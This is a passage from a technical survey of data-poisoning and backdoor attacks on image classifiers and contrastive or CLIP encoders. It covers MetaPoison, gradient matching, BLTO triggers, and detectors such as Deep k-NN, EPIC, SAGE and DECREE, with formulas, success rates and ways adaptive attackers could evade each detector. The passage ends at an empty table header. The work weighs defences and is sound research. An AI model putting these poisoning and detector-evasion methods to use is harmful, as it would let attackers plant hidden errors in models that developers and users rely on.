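An even simpler check compares stored states with each other and needs no model. In data stored as sequences, each intermediate state appears twice, as the outcome of one step and the start of the next. The main attack changes only the first copy, so comparing the two copies would reveal every altered step except those at the end of a sequence. Hu and colleagues built a variant that changes both copies. With 5% of transitions selected for poisoning, this variant lowered the walking humanoid's return to 784. The average deviation was 0.102, compared with about 0.090 for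 clean data.

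## Slightly altered training images that cause one chosen error

In the experiments so far, only programs inspected the data. A person looking through the photographs would quickly notice a dog labelled "frog". To avoid being caught this way, an attacker can use a clean-label attack, which leaves every label correct and changes the pixels so little that the pictures look the same. The attacker usually wants to cause a single error, such as making any network trained on the poisoned data classify one particular photograph of a bird as a dog.

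Call the chosen image $x_t$ and the wrong class $y_{\text{adv}}$. The attacker adds a small change $\delta_i$ to each of a few ordinary training images $x_i$ and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell(w^*(\delta);\, x_t, y_{\text{adv}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon, \quad w^*(\delta) \in \arg\min_w L(D \cup P(\delta),\, w).$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ restricts how much each colour value can change in every altered image. Colour values are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and typical limits are 8 and 16, or 3% and 6% of the range. This is the only constraint that makes the attack harder to detect. These attacks leave out the term that rewards good performance on all other inputs, because small changes to 1% of the images hardly affect the rest of the network's behaviour.

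The best-known early attacks of this kind avoided the nested problem. In feature collision, introduced by Shafahi and colleagues in 2018, the attacker alters a photograph of a frog so that it still looks like a frog but its features, the numbers a network's second-last layer computes for an image, nearly match those of a target airplane. If a victim downloads the same network and retrains only its last layer with the altered photograph in the training set, the network can't separate the two images and gives the airplane the frog's label. But the attack relies on the features staying the same. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) tested it on networks trained from scratch, and it failed at every share of poisoned images they tried.

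### Two simulated steps of training

Huang and colleagues returned to the nested problem. Simulating the victim's whole training run for every small change to the poison would cost far too much, so they simulated two steps. Starting from a surrogate network with parameters $w_0$, they computed

$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta\, \nabla_w L(D \cup P,\, w_0), \qquad w_2 = w_1 - \eta\, \nabla_w L(D \cup P,\, w_1),$$

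where $\eta$ is the step size, and then moved the poisoned pixels in the direction that lowers $\ell(w_2; x_t, y_{\text{adv}})$. The chain rule carries the calculation back through the two steps, as it does through the whole run in REPLAY. After each update they cut back any change that exceeded the limit.

Two steps can be enough because the latest steps often matter most. In the one-parameter regression example, each step counts half as much as the one after it, so the last two supply three quarters of the full hypergradient. Huang and colleagues give two more reasons to simulate only a few steps. Numerical errors grow with every simulated step, and an exact gradient for one training run would fit the poison to the random choices of that run. Muñoz-González and colleagues had simulated 60 to 200 steps for deep networks, but their attacks had so little success that they thought such networks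 were more resistant to poisoning than other models.

The simulation also needs starting parameters, but the attacker knows neither the victim's initial parameters nor when a given poisoned image will come up in training. Poisons made with a single surrogate worked on that network at that stage of training but failed on others. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates at different stages, from barely trained to trained for about 24 epochs (passes through the data). For each update of the poison, they ran the two-step simulation from all 24 and averaged the results. Every surrogate then trained for one more epoch on clean data, and any that reached the last stage started again from new random parameters. The poison was finished after 60 updates. Making 500 poisoned images took about six hours on one graphics processor.

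The attack could change each colour value by up to 8. It could also slightly recolour the whole image, within a tighter limit than the recolouring technique originally used.

With 1% poison, which is 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes. An attack counted as a success only if the victim network put the target image in the class the attacker had chosen. Each test covered 60 victim networks, six trained for each of ten target images. Success fell steeply between 1% and 0.1% poison, but five altered images were sometimes enough, and occasionally one was. Poisons made on ResNet20 worked at least 72% of the time on all three network types tested, whereas those made on VGG13 worked on only 26% of ResNet20 victims. With 0.5% poison, the attack also worked more than 15% of the time against Google's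 Cloud AutoML, a service whose customers cannot see the network or training procedure.

Huang and colleagues also found that when the victim retrained an existing network, their poisons, unlike feature-collision poisons, were not close to the target in feature space or even among the images of the target's class. The attacker's objective depends only on what the trained network does with $x_t$, so the poisons don't have to resemble the target in any layer. Here the nesting does help hide the attack, because it removes the closeness to the target that is a clue to feature-collision poisons.

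### Matching one gradient

MetaPoison still takes a lot of compute. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that one attack uses as much as about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. Their own method, gradient matching, does not simulate training.

If the attacker could add the target bird to the training data with the label "dog", the network would simply learn the error. The clean-label rule forbids that. But training uses an image only through its gradient, so other images with a similar gradient should teach the same error. Let $a = \nabla_w \ell(w; x_t, y_{\text{adv}})$ be the gradient of the mislabelled target, and let $g$ be the gradient the victim actually follows. Write $\ell_{\text{adv}}(w)$ for the loss on the mislabelled target, and suppose that its gradient changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of distance. Then one training step satisfies

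$$\ell_{\text{adv}}(w - \eta g) \;\le\; \ell_{\text{adv}}(w) - \eta\, a^\top g + \tfrac12 \Lambda\, \eta^2 \lVert g \rVert^2.$$

If $a$ and $g$ are less than 90 degrees apart, the middle term lowers the loss, and for a small enough step it outweighs the last term. The victim takes the step only to fit the training data, but it also moves the model towards the chosen error.

The attacker controls only the poison's part of the gradient, $g_P = \sum_i \nabla_w \ell(w; x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$, and chooses the pixel changes to make it point the same way as $a$:

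$$\min_{\delta} \; 1 - \frac{a^\top g_P(\delta)}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert g_P(\delta) \rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Geiping and colleagues matched only the gradients' direction because their size changes greatly during training. When they matched size as well, the success rate fell from 91% to 61%.

In this formula $w$ is fixed at the parameters of one network trained on clean data. It no longer depends on the poison, so changing the poison requires no retraining. Gradient matching replaces the inner problem with the condition that training should push these parameters in a chosen direction. Gradient Cancelling also fixes the parameters, but at those of a bad model, where all the gradients must add up to zero.

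The substitution is exact only under a strong assumption. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the angle between $a$ and $g$ stays well under 90 degrees from some point in training onwards, and the steps are small enough, training approaches a point where the gradient of the adversarial loss is zero. But the attacker matches gradients at one setting of the parameters, while the victim's parameters pass through thousands of others and the victim also trains on clean images. To see whether the match carries over, Geiping and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle throughout training. On average, it stayed positive to the end with poisoned data but turned negative after the first phase with clean data.

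Feature collision is a special case of gradient matching, as *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) helps to explain. If the victim retrains only the last layer, an example's gradient is proportional to its features. All the poisons carry the label $y_{\text{adv}}$, so matching gradients means making a weighted sum of their features point in the same direction as the target's. One poison with the same features as the target does this. So do two equally weighted poisons with features $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ when the target is at $(1, 1)$. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) describes an attack of this second kind, which surrounds the target with poisons. When the victim trains from scratch, the gradient covers the parameters of every layer, and an image can move them in the direction the attacker wants without having features close to the target's.

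### How often gradient matching works

The attacker alters photographs of dogs so that the network classifies a bird as a dog. Geiping and colleagues took 250 small steps from each of eight random starting points and kept the best match. Victims usually train on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of their images. When the attacker ignored this, the success rate fell to 32.5%. Applying the same random transformations while making the poison raised it to 91%.

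| Data | Attack | Poison share | Pixel limit | Victim | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MetaPoison | 1% | 16 | ResNet-18 | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient matching | 1% | 16 | ResNet-18 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient matching | 1% | 8 | ResNet-18 | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient matching | 1% | 8 | VGG11 | 8% |
| ImageNet | Gradient matching | 0.05% | 8 | ResNet-18 | 80% |

In all the gradient-matching rows, the attacker used a ResNet-18 as the surrogate. Using surrogates of three network types raised success on VGG11 from 8% to 35%. ImageNet has more than a million photographs, so 0.05% of it is several hundred images. The 80% figure comes from only ten training runs, but nobody had previously managed this attack on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. Making the poison took less than four hours of processor time, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison.

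The attack is much weaker against several targets at once. With 1% of the training images poisoned, success on CIFAR-10 fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four, because each target has its own gradient direction to match. Researchers have since adapted gradient matching to the training text of language models. Witches' Brew has also been a test case for conformal separability, an idea from theoretical work on detection.

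### Checks that the poisons pass

The most obvious check is to have a person look at the images. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) asked people to pick clean images out of poisoned datasets. People were good at spotting poisoned images with wrong labels, but when the attacker had changed only the pixels, they did little better than chance and worse than most automated methods.

Testing the finished network's accuracy doesn't reveal the poison either. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Geiping and colleagues, accuracy was about 92.2% without poison and 92.1% with it. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is nearly 0.3 points, so a developer could not distinguish a 0.1-point drop from chance. As with a backdoor, the developer would see the chosen error only by testing the right input, which here is the target image.

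An outlier filter did slightly better than chance. Of the 500 images it removed from the poisoned class, 248 were poisons, while random removal would catch about 200. But this attack altered 4% of CIFAR-10, all in one class, so 2,000 of that class's 5,000 images were poisons. The filter's baseline for what was normal in that class therefore came from data that was 40% poisoned. The usual attack alters 1% of the dataset, or 10% of the class, and a filter might isolate those poisons more easily.

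### A vote among neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, built a detector that exploits a weakness of feature collision. If an image labelled "frog" is altered so that its features closely match an airplane's, its nearest neighbours in feature space are airplanes. Deep k-NN finds the $k$ training images with the most similar features to each image and discards the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. The method needs labels for the whole training set and a network that computes trustworthy features, which in the experiments was a network trained on clean data.

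The defender also has to choose $k$. If there are $n$ poisons around the target, at most $n - 1$ of a poison's neighbours are other poisons, so poisons can't form a majority once $k$ is at least $2n$. The defender doesn't know $n$, but can choose a generous $k$. Peri and colleagues recommend between one and two times the number of images per class. Much larger values remove too many clean images.

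Deep k-NN found 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and also removed 0.6% of the clean images. It found all 510 poisons from convex polytope, a related attack that surrounds the target with poisons, and removed 4.3% of the clean images. No attack succeeded after the filtering. The tests included only poisons that had worked without a defence, which were probably closest to the target and so easiest to detect.

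The vote also depends on the target's class having enough images to win it. According to *Bullseye Polytope*, most poisons pass when they outnumber the images of that class. Peri and colleagues suggest duplicating images from small classes before the vote, which restored nearly perfect protection in their tests.

Deep k-NN did less well in later tests. Yang and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of gradient matching only from 25% to 21%. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) reported in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that it reduced the success rate of the Bullseye Polytope attack only from 100% to 75%, even though that attack does place its poisons around the target.

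The fullest count comes from *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), which ran several detectors on the same poisoned datasets. Out of 500 gradient-matching poisons, Deep k-NN found on average 19 at a pixel limit of 8, 39 at a limit of 16, and 56 at a limit of 22. For the Bullseye Polytope attack, it found 65, 176 and 219. A looser limit lets the attacker move an image's features further from its own class and closer to the target, which makes the poison easier to find. The limit is meant to hide the changes from people, but it also helps hide the poison from a program that compares features. This may be why Deep k-NN found almost every feature-collision poison in the original tests, which penalised pixel changes without capping them, but fewer than a quarter of those in *SAGE*.

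### Dropping isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues looked for poisoned images using gradients instead of features. They tried different subsets of 500 gradient-matching poisons and found that about 8%, or 40 images, were enough to cause the error. They call these images effective poisons. Most images can't be changed enough within the pixel limit to reproduce the target's gradient. When the victim retrains only the last layer, the gradient has far fewer dimensions to match, and about 90% of the poisons are effective.

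As training goes on, an effective poison's gradient moves away from those of its class and towards the target's. Each poison starts from a different photograph and follows its own path, so for a while its gradient resembles no other. EPIC, the detector of Yang and colleagues, looks for this isolation:

1. Train normally for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, choose a set of central examples, amounting to 10% to 30% of the data, so that every image has a gradient close to that of some central example.
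3. Assign every image to the closest central example, and drop the central examples to which no other image belongs.
4. Train on what is left for a few epochs and repeat.

EPIC saves time by comparing gradients only with respect to the input of the last layer. It needs no verified images or clean network. On 100 datasets poisoned by gradient matching, its mildest setting reduced attack success from 45% to 2.3% and accuracy from 95.0% to 92.5%. Its strictest setting reduced attack success to 0.7% and accuracy to 87.1%. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) still called EPIC the state of the art in detecting clean-label poison.

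Yang and colleagues write that EPIC drops only a small number of clean examples, but Han and colleagues found that, on networks trained from scratch, it removed between 19,405 and 20,174 of the 50,000 images on average, including only 57 to 60 of the 500 poisons. Removing 40% of the images at random would have caught about 200 poisons, so an image that EPIC flags is less likely to be poisoned than one picked at random. This needn't contradict its success in stopping the attack. The 40 or so effective poisons may be among those it removes, while the others have gradients that resemble one another and so are never isolated. In that case EPIC protects the model well but detects poisons very poorly, and a defender would learn almost nothing from the flagged images about whether an attack had taken place.

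### Twenty-two verified images

In October 2026, Han and colleagues proposed SAGE, a detector that compares each training image with a small set of images already verified as clean or poisoned. In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, this set had 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones.

That is far too few to train a classifier, so SAGE learns how to compare images from a separate dataset, CIFAR-100. During training, the network must predict the classes of some images from their similarity to others whose classes it has. This puts similar images close together in its feature space. The network then stays fixed, and SAGE gives each image $i$ in the suspect dataset the score

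$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $j$ runs over the verified images, $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the features, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5.

Suppose an image has similarity $s_p$ to each of the two verified poisons and $s_c$ to each of the 20 clean images. The poisons outweigh the clean images if $2e^{\tau s_p} \ge 20e^{\tau s_c}$, so $s_p$ must exceed $s_c$ by at least $\ln(10)/\tau$. With $\tau = 13$, one of the values in the paper, that is 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1.

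The table gives average results from Han and colleagues. They used 500 poisons with a pixel limit of 16 on CIFAR-10, and 250 poisons with a pixel limit of 8 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes.

| Attack | Detector | Poisons found | Clean images removed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | none | – | – | 95% |
| | Deep k-NN | 39 | 186 | 10% |
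| | EPIC | 60 | 20,115 | 5% |
| | SAGE | 480 | 417 | 5% |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | none | – | – | 100% |
| | Deep k-NN | 176 | 188 | 0% |
| | EPIC | 481 | 8,756 | 15% |
| | SAGE | 496 | 336 | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope, Tiny ImageNet | none | – | – | 30% |
| | Deep k-NN | 78 | 143 | 20% |
| | EPIC | 87 | 39,949 | 30% |
| | SAGE | 126 | 61 | 10% |

In all nine CIFAR-10 settings, which also included feature collision and other pixel limits, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. Against gradient matching, it removed at most 900 images in total on average in any setting, while EPIC removed over 19,000. SAGE's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was between 0.5% and 1%, but because poisoned images are rare, a third to a half of the images it removed were clean.

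So gradient-matching poisons share something that a program can measure, even though checking their neighbours' labels or their gradients missed most of them. SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where it missed half of the poisons, although catching the other half cut the attack's success from 30% to 10%. It also did less well against four clean-label backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time.

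The success rates for gradient matching may overstate how well the defences work. Without a defence, the networks reached 94.9% accuracy. They reached only 90.1% after Deep k-NN removed about 225 images, and 89.9% after SAGE removed about 900. Removing 225 of 50,000 images could hardly lower accuracy by nearly five points, so the defended networks were probably trained differently. That alone could have weakened the attack, since gradient matching is sensitive to how the victim trains. Yang and colleagues saw its success rise from 25% to 45% when training lasted 200 epochs instead of 40. A difference in training would also explain how Deep k-NN could miss more than 90% of the poisons and still appear to stop most attacks. The counts of poisons found are unaffected, because SAGE and Deep k-NN examine the images before the victim trains on them.

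### Where would the verified images come from?

SAGE needs someone to find two poisons first. If 1% of the data are poisoned, an inspector who recognised every poison would have to check about 200 random images to find two. But in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, which Han and colleagues cite, 48 annotators missed more than 86% of the poisons with altered pixels and correct labels. At that rate, an inspector would have to check about 1,400 images. If only 0.05% of the data are poisoned, as in the ImageNet attack, even an inspector who recognised every poison would have to check about 4,000.

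Han and colleagues accept that a quick look isn't enough to find the two poisoned examples SAGE needs, and suggest forensic analysis or investigating an incident instead. An investigation seems the more plausible source. Once the network has misclassified the target, the defender knows which image the attacker wanted and which class the poisons probably belong to. If the attacker altered photographs available elsewhere, comparing them with the originals would reveal the changes. SAGE could then find the remaining poisons so that the network can be retrained without them. This makes SAGE useful for cleaning up after an attack, but a developer who has no reason to suspect one doesn't have the two examples.

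The number of clean examples SAGE uses grows with the number of classes. At two per class, it uses 400 for Tiny ImageNet and 2,000 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random instead of taking the same number from each class, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200, and needed about five verified poisons to find most of the others.

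Some of the "clean" images might also be poisoned. Zeng and colleagues found that another detector caught 99.95% of poisons when it had 100 clean reference images, but 3% when one of the 100 was poisoned. Han and colleagues didn't test SAGE for this. In the simplified case above, where all poisons are equally similar to one another, one poison wrongly marked as clean raises the required gap in similarity from 0.18 to 0.23, and SAGE might still work. Two wrongly marked poisons would cancel out the two known poisons, so no poison could reach a score of 0.5. If 10% of one class is poisoned and inspectors can't tell which images are affected, the chance that at least one of the two "clean" images from that class is a poison is 19%, and the chance that both are is 1%.

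Meta-Sift, a method from Zeng and colleagues, can supply the clean images without anyone inspecting the data, but not the two verified poisons. It also solves a bi-level problem, searching for the split of a dataset that makes a model trained on one part do worst on the other. Because poisoned data differ from clean data, the worst split should separate them. In their tests, every image it selected as clean was clean under a wide range of attacks.

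### No test against an attacker who knows the detector

None of the papers that introduced these three detectors tested them against an adaptive attack. Peri and colleagues tested Deep k-NN on existing attacks and said their results showed the need for more adaptive ones. Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the defence, but most of their experiments used poisoned datasets that others had published before EPIC existed. Han and colleagues discussed several ways to attack SAGE but left testing them to future work.

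Geiping and colleagues (2021) point out that an attacker can minimise any measure of abnormality that a filter uses. In gradient matching, the attacker would add the detector's score to the objective as a penalty, much as the stealthy regression attack penalises its risk of detection. Against Deep k-NN, the penalty could apply to poisons whose features lie far from those of their own class. Few gradient-matching poisons fail the neighbour vote even without this penalty, so adding it might make the attack only slightly harder.

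To evade EPIC, an attacker would need effective poisons that have similar gradients throughout training, so that none is isolated. Yang and colleagues argue that finding them would take a prohibitive amount of computation and that the requirement might weaken the attack. They may be right, but people once said that solving the nested problem for deep networks would take too much computation as well.

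To evade SAGE, an attacker would want each poison's features to look unlike those of the verified poisons. Han and colleagues note that the attacker has neither the feature network nor the list of verified images. Lacking the network may not be much of an obstacle, because it takes about half an hour to train on public data and an attacker could train a similar one as a surrogate. The attacker doesn't need the list either, because the two poisons the defender has found are among the attacker's own 500, and the attacker can make all 500 differ from one another. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this strategy targets SAGE's central premise, and expect it to make each poison less effective.

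Poisons need similar gradients to escape EPIC and dissimilar features to escape SAGE. Running both defences would make the attacker's problem harder, unless the attacker could find images that meet both requirements, but nobody has tried this combination.

One defence has been tested against adaptive versions of these attacks, but it doesn't detect the poisoned images, so they stay in the dataset without the developer knowing. Geiping and colleagues (2021) generate new poisons during training and teach the network to classify images correctly despite them. In the adaptive tests, the attacker trains a surrogate with the same defence before making the poison. Over 20 trials, the defence cut the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0%, and that of MetaPoison from about 70% to 10%. When Yang and colleagues ran it at the same strength, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 88.0%, and training took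 almost ten times as long.

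## Backdoor triggers optimised against simulated training

MetaPoison and gradient matching cause an error on one image chosen in advance. A backdoor is more flexible because it works on any image to which the attacker adds the trigger. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a nested optimisation problem to design such a trigger for models that learn without labels. The attack, BLTO, evaded all four detectors tested in the paper. Other researchers have since tested newer detectors on it, with very different results.

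### Learning without labels

Contrastive learning trains an encoder, a network that computes an image's features. For each unlabelled image, the training program makes two randomly altered copies, or views, by cropping it and changing its colours. The encoder learns to give the two views similar features and to give different images different ones. A developer can then train a small classifier on the features, using far fewer labels than usual. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, give a common form of the loss for a view $x_i$ whose partner is $x_i^+$:

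$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(f(x_i)\cdot f(x_i^+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The numerator pulls the two views together. The denominator pushes $x_i$ away from the other images in the batch, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly this push concentrates on the most similar ones. SimCLR uses this loss. Two other methods, BYOL and SimSiam, use different mechanisms to stop all the features from becoming identical.

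Earlier attackers added a fixed pattern to some images of the target class, such as trucks. If one view of an image contains the pattern and the other shows part of the truck, training pulls their representations together, and the encoder may learn to associate the pattern with trucks.

Two parts of the training interfere with this. First, random alterations can destroy the pattern. CTRL, an attack that hides a fixed signal in an image's frequencies, succeeded 36% of the time on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but only 1% of the time when the victim also blurred the views at random. Second, training pushes the features of different images apart, including those of the poisoned trucks, which encourages the encoder to ignore the pattern they share. Sun and colleagues tracked the features of triggered images during training and found that fixed patterns never brought them very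 close to the target class.

### The encoder and the trigger take turns

BLTO replaces the fixed pattern with a generator $g_\psi$, a small network with parameters $\psi$ that computes a different faint pattern for each image. It can change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. Let $R$ be a set of target-class images, $r$ one of them, $x$ any clean image, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ random alterations. The attacker's problem is

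$$\max_\psi \; \mathbb{E}\; S\Big(f_{w^*}\big(t_1(g_\psi(x))\big),\; f_{w^*}\big(t_2(r)\big)\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w L\big(D \cup g_\psi(R),\, w\big),$$

where $S$ measures similarity and $L$ is the contrastive loss. In the inner problem, a surrogate encoder trains on clean images and triggered trucks. In the outer problem, the generator learns to make triggered images of every kind resemble trucks to that encoder, even after random alterations.

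The trigger appears at both levels, which changes the mathematics. In the earlier attacks, the poison affected the attacker's objective $A$ only through the trained parameters. Here it also affects $A$ directly, through the triggered test image:

$$\frac{dA}{d\psi} = \frac{\partial A}{\partial \psi} + \left(\frac{dw^*}{d\psi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w A.$$

Sun and colleagues leave out the second term, which is the reason hypergradients take so much computation. They train the encoder for some steps on the current poison, hold it fixed while they improve the generator for some steps, make new poison with the improved generator, and repeat. Occasionally they restart the encoder from new random parameters, so that the search doesn't settle on a trigger that works on only one encoder.

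The attacker therefore never calculates how a change in the poison would change the encoder, but simulating training still helps. Without the inner updates, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 72% against SimCLR and from 85% to 17% against SimSiam. Without the outer updates, the success rate was about 12%, close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes.

### How well the trigger transfers

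The attacker prepared the trigger with SimSiam and poisoned 1% of the training images. The table shows how often a classifier built on the victim's encoder put triggered images in the target class.

| Data | Attack | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 32% | 24% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | BLTO | 91% | 95% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | CTRL | 53% | 86% | 65% |
| CIFAR-100 | BLTO | 90% | 92% | 86% |
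| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 47% | 43% | 36% |
| ImageNet-100 | BLTO | 96% | 99.8% | 99% |

Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The trigger also worked at least 87% of the time on eight network types with CIFAR-10, and 83% of the time with ImageNet-100 on a vision transformer, which has a quite different design.

Altering 1% of the training images meant altering a much larger share of one class. On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 500 of the 5,000 truck images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the attacker altered every apple image in the training set. On ImageNet-100, the attacker altered all 1,300 nautilus images. An attacker who supplies some of the images on a public website would rarely control that much of a class.

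In a separate test on SimCLR, BLTO succeeded 82% of the time at a temperature of 0.8, but 27% at 0.5 and 12% at 0.2. A drop makes sense because low temperatures push similar images apart harder. An image with similarity 0.9 counts $e^{0.4/\tau}$ times as much as one with similarity 0.5, which is 1.6 times at $\tau = 0.8$ and 7.4 times at $\tau = 0.2$. But the 12% result is hard to reconcile with an earlier experiment where the attack worked well, because Sun and colleagues give 0.2 as the temperature there too. They don't explain the difference.

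### Reconstructing the trigger

Many backdoor detectors try to recover the trigger from the trained model. Neural Cleanse, the best known, takes each class $y$ in turn and looks for a small patch that sends every image to that class:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_x \ell\big((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta;\; y\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the patch's content and the mask $m$ sets how much the patch covers each pixel. The last term keeps the mask small. Changing a model's prediction from dog to truck normally takes a large patch, but a small one is enough if the model has a backdoor that targets the truck class. If one class needs a far smaller mask than the others, the defender suspects a backdoor. The test measures how unusual that mask is with an anomaly index, and flags the model if the index exceeds 2.

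Neural Cleanse needs output classes, which an encoder lacks, so Sun and colleagues attached a classifier to the poisoned CIFAR-10 encoder and got an anomaly index of 1.34. SSL-Cleanse, which clusters the encoder's features and treats the clusters as classes, gave 1.56.

DECREE does not need classes. It looks for a small patch that gives all images nearly the same features. This relies on the features of triggered images being highly concentrated, as *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) describes them. DECREE flags an encoder if the patch's normalised size is below 0.1. The patches for BLTO's encoders were above that size, so DECREE did not flag them.

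All three methods assume that one compact, reusable pattern activates the backdoor. This is probably the assumption that failed with BLTO, whose patterns cover the whole image and vary with its content, so no small patch imitates them well. The concentration assumption seems to have held, since Sun and colleagues found that BLTO's triggered images spread out less than those of the older attacks. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise write in their survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, that reconstruction tools work against reusable patches but struggle when the trigger depends on the input.

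Researchers have since adapted reconstruction to CLIP, a model that applies contrastive learning to images and their captions. *InverTune* (2025) explains that the older methods don't carry over directly because the target is now text and need not belong to a fixed list of classes. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) reconstructs the backdoor's features instead of its pixels. In one setting, this caught 92% of the backdoored CLIP models, and 87% of the models it flagged had a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) deals with an attacker who leaves both encoders intact and corrupts only the learned prompts that adapt CLIP to a task, so a defender who checked the image encoder would find nothing wrong with it.

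### Looking for odd features in the training data

A defender who has the training data can look for the poison in it. They can split the features of each class into two clusters and check whether one is small and distinct. They can also use the spectral signature method, which removes the images in each class whose features lie furthest out along the direction of greatest variation. Sever does the same with gradients.

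Some algebra shows when the spectral method can work. Suppose a share $p$ of a class is poisoned, and the poison shifts those images' features by a vector $u$. This adds $p(1-p)\lVert u \rVert^2$ to the variance along $u$. For the poison to determine the main direction, this has to exceed the largest variance $s^2$ that clean images have in any direction, so roughly

$$\lVert u \rVert > \frac{s}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

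With 10% of the trucks poisoned, the shift must be more than 3.3 standard deviations. Without labels, the defender can't isolate the trucks, so $p$ is 1% and the shift must be about 10 standard deviations. When the attacker has altered every apple, $p = 1$ and the poison adds no variance within the class, because no clean apples remain for comparison. BLTO is also designed to keep $u$ small by making triggered images look like the target class. Sun and colleagues didn't test either method on BLTO, so any claim about how the methods would perform is a prediction.

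ASSET finds suspicious images by solving two opposed problems. *DeDe* (2024), which introduces a later detector, describes ASSET as training a model to lower a loss on a small clean set while raising it on the suspect data. The two effects cancel out for clean images and leave the poison with a high loss. On CIFAR-10 poisoned by BLTO, ASSET flagged 5.4% of the poisoned images and 32.2% of the clean ones, or about 27 of 501 poisoned images and 15,900 clean ones. Flagging images at random at the same rate would have caught about 160 of the poisoned images. ASSET relies on a model treating poison differently from clean data, but BLTO's poisoned trucks are real trucks with faint changes. Judging by the result, they looked more normal than the average clean image.

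### Disturbing the input

A third family of detectors works after deployment by altering an incoming image, for example by blending it with others or adding noise, and checking how the model's prediction changes. Some flag the image if the prediction is unusually stable, assuming that a strong trigger dominates the rest of the image. Others flag it if the prediction changes unusually easily, assuming that small alterations destroy the trigger.

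BLTO optimises its trigger to survive cropping, recolouring and blurring, which should help it evade detectors that rely on triggers being fragile. The same robustness might expose it to detectors that rely on triggers being stable, although blending the image with a second one would also weaken such a faint pattern. Sun and colleagues did not run this kind of test.

### A simple detector that works on CLIP

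Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that poison in CLIP's training data is easy to detect. (This is not the Huang of MetaPoison.) They train CLIP on the suspect data, draw random batches of 1,024 images, and measure how isolated each image's features are. One of their scores is

$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)},$$

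where $d_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour and $o$ runs over the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$. A score well above 1 means that the image has more empty space around it than its neighbours have.

The k-NN filter failed in the experiments of Koh and colleagues because the poisoned points were close together, so their nearest neighbours were also poisoned. Random batches avoid this problem. If 0.1% of the data are poisoned, a batch of 1,024 contains about one poisoned image, and its neighbours are clean. The trigger gives the poisoned image different features from its neighbours, making it an outlier.

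With BLTO's trigger and a ResNet-50 image encoder, a poisoned image had a higher score than a clean one 99.86% of the time. Cognitive Distillation, an older backdoor detector, reached 97.6% but took 11 hours, compared with 15 minutes for the new scores. Discarding the most isolated 10% of the data and retraining brought the attack's success rate below 1% for most of the triggers that Huang and colleagues tested, without much loss of accuracy. This protects the model but doesn't identify the poison precisely. A poisoning rate of 0.1% in 2.3 million image-caption pairs is 2,300 poisoned pairs, so at least 99% of the 230,000 discarded pairs were clean.

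The same scores revealed a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. In the public dataset, 798 similar images had the same caption about birthday-cake candles. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from a public model trained on a related, larger dataset, and the trigger worked on 99% of the test photographs.

### Why the same detector fails on image-only encoders

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared this local-outlier detector with others on several attacks, scoring each detector by its average precision as it flags more and more images. The test seems to have used equal numbers of clean and triggered images, so guessing would score about 0.5. SSL Backdoor and CLIP Backdoor both use a fixed visible patch.

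| Attack | Encoder learns from | Attack success | Local outliers | DECREE | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
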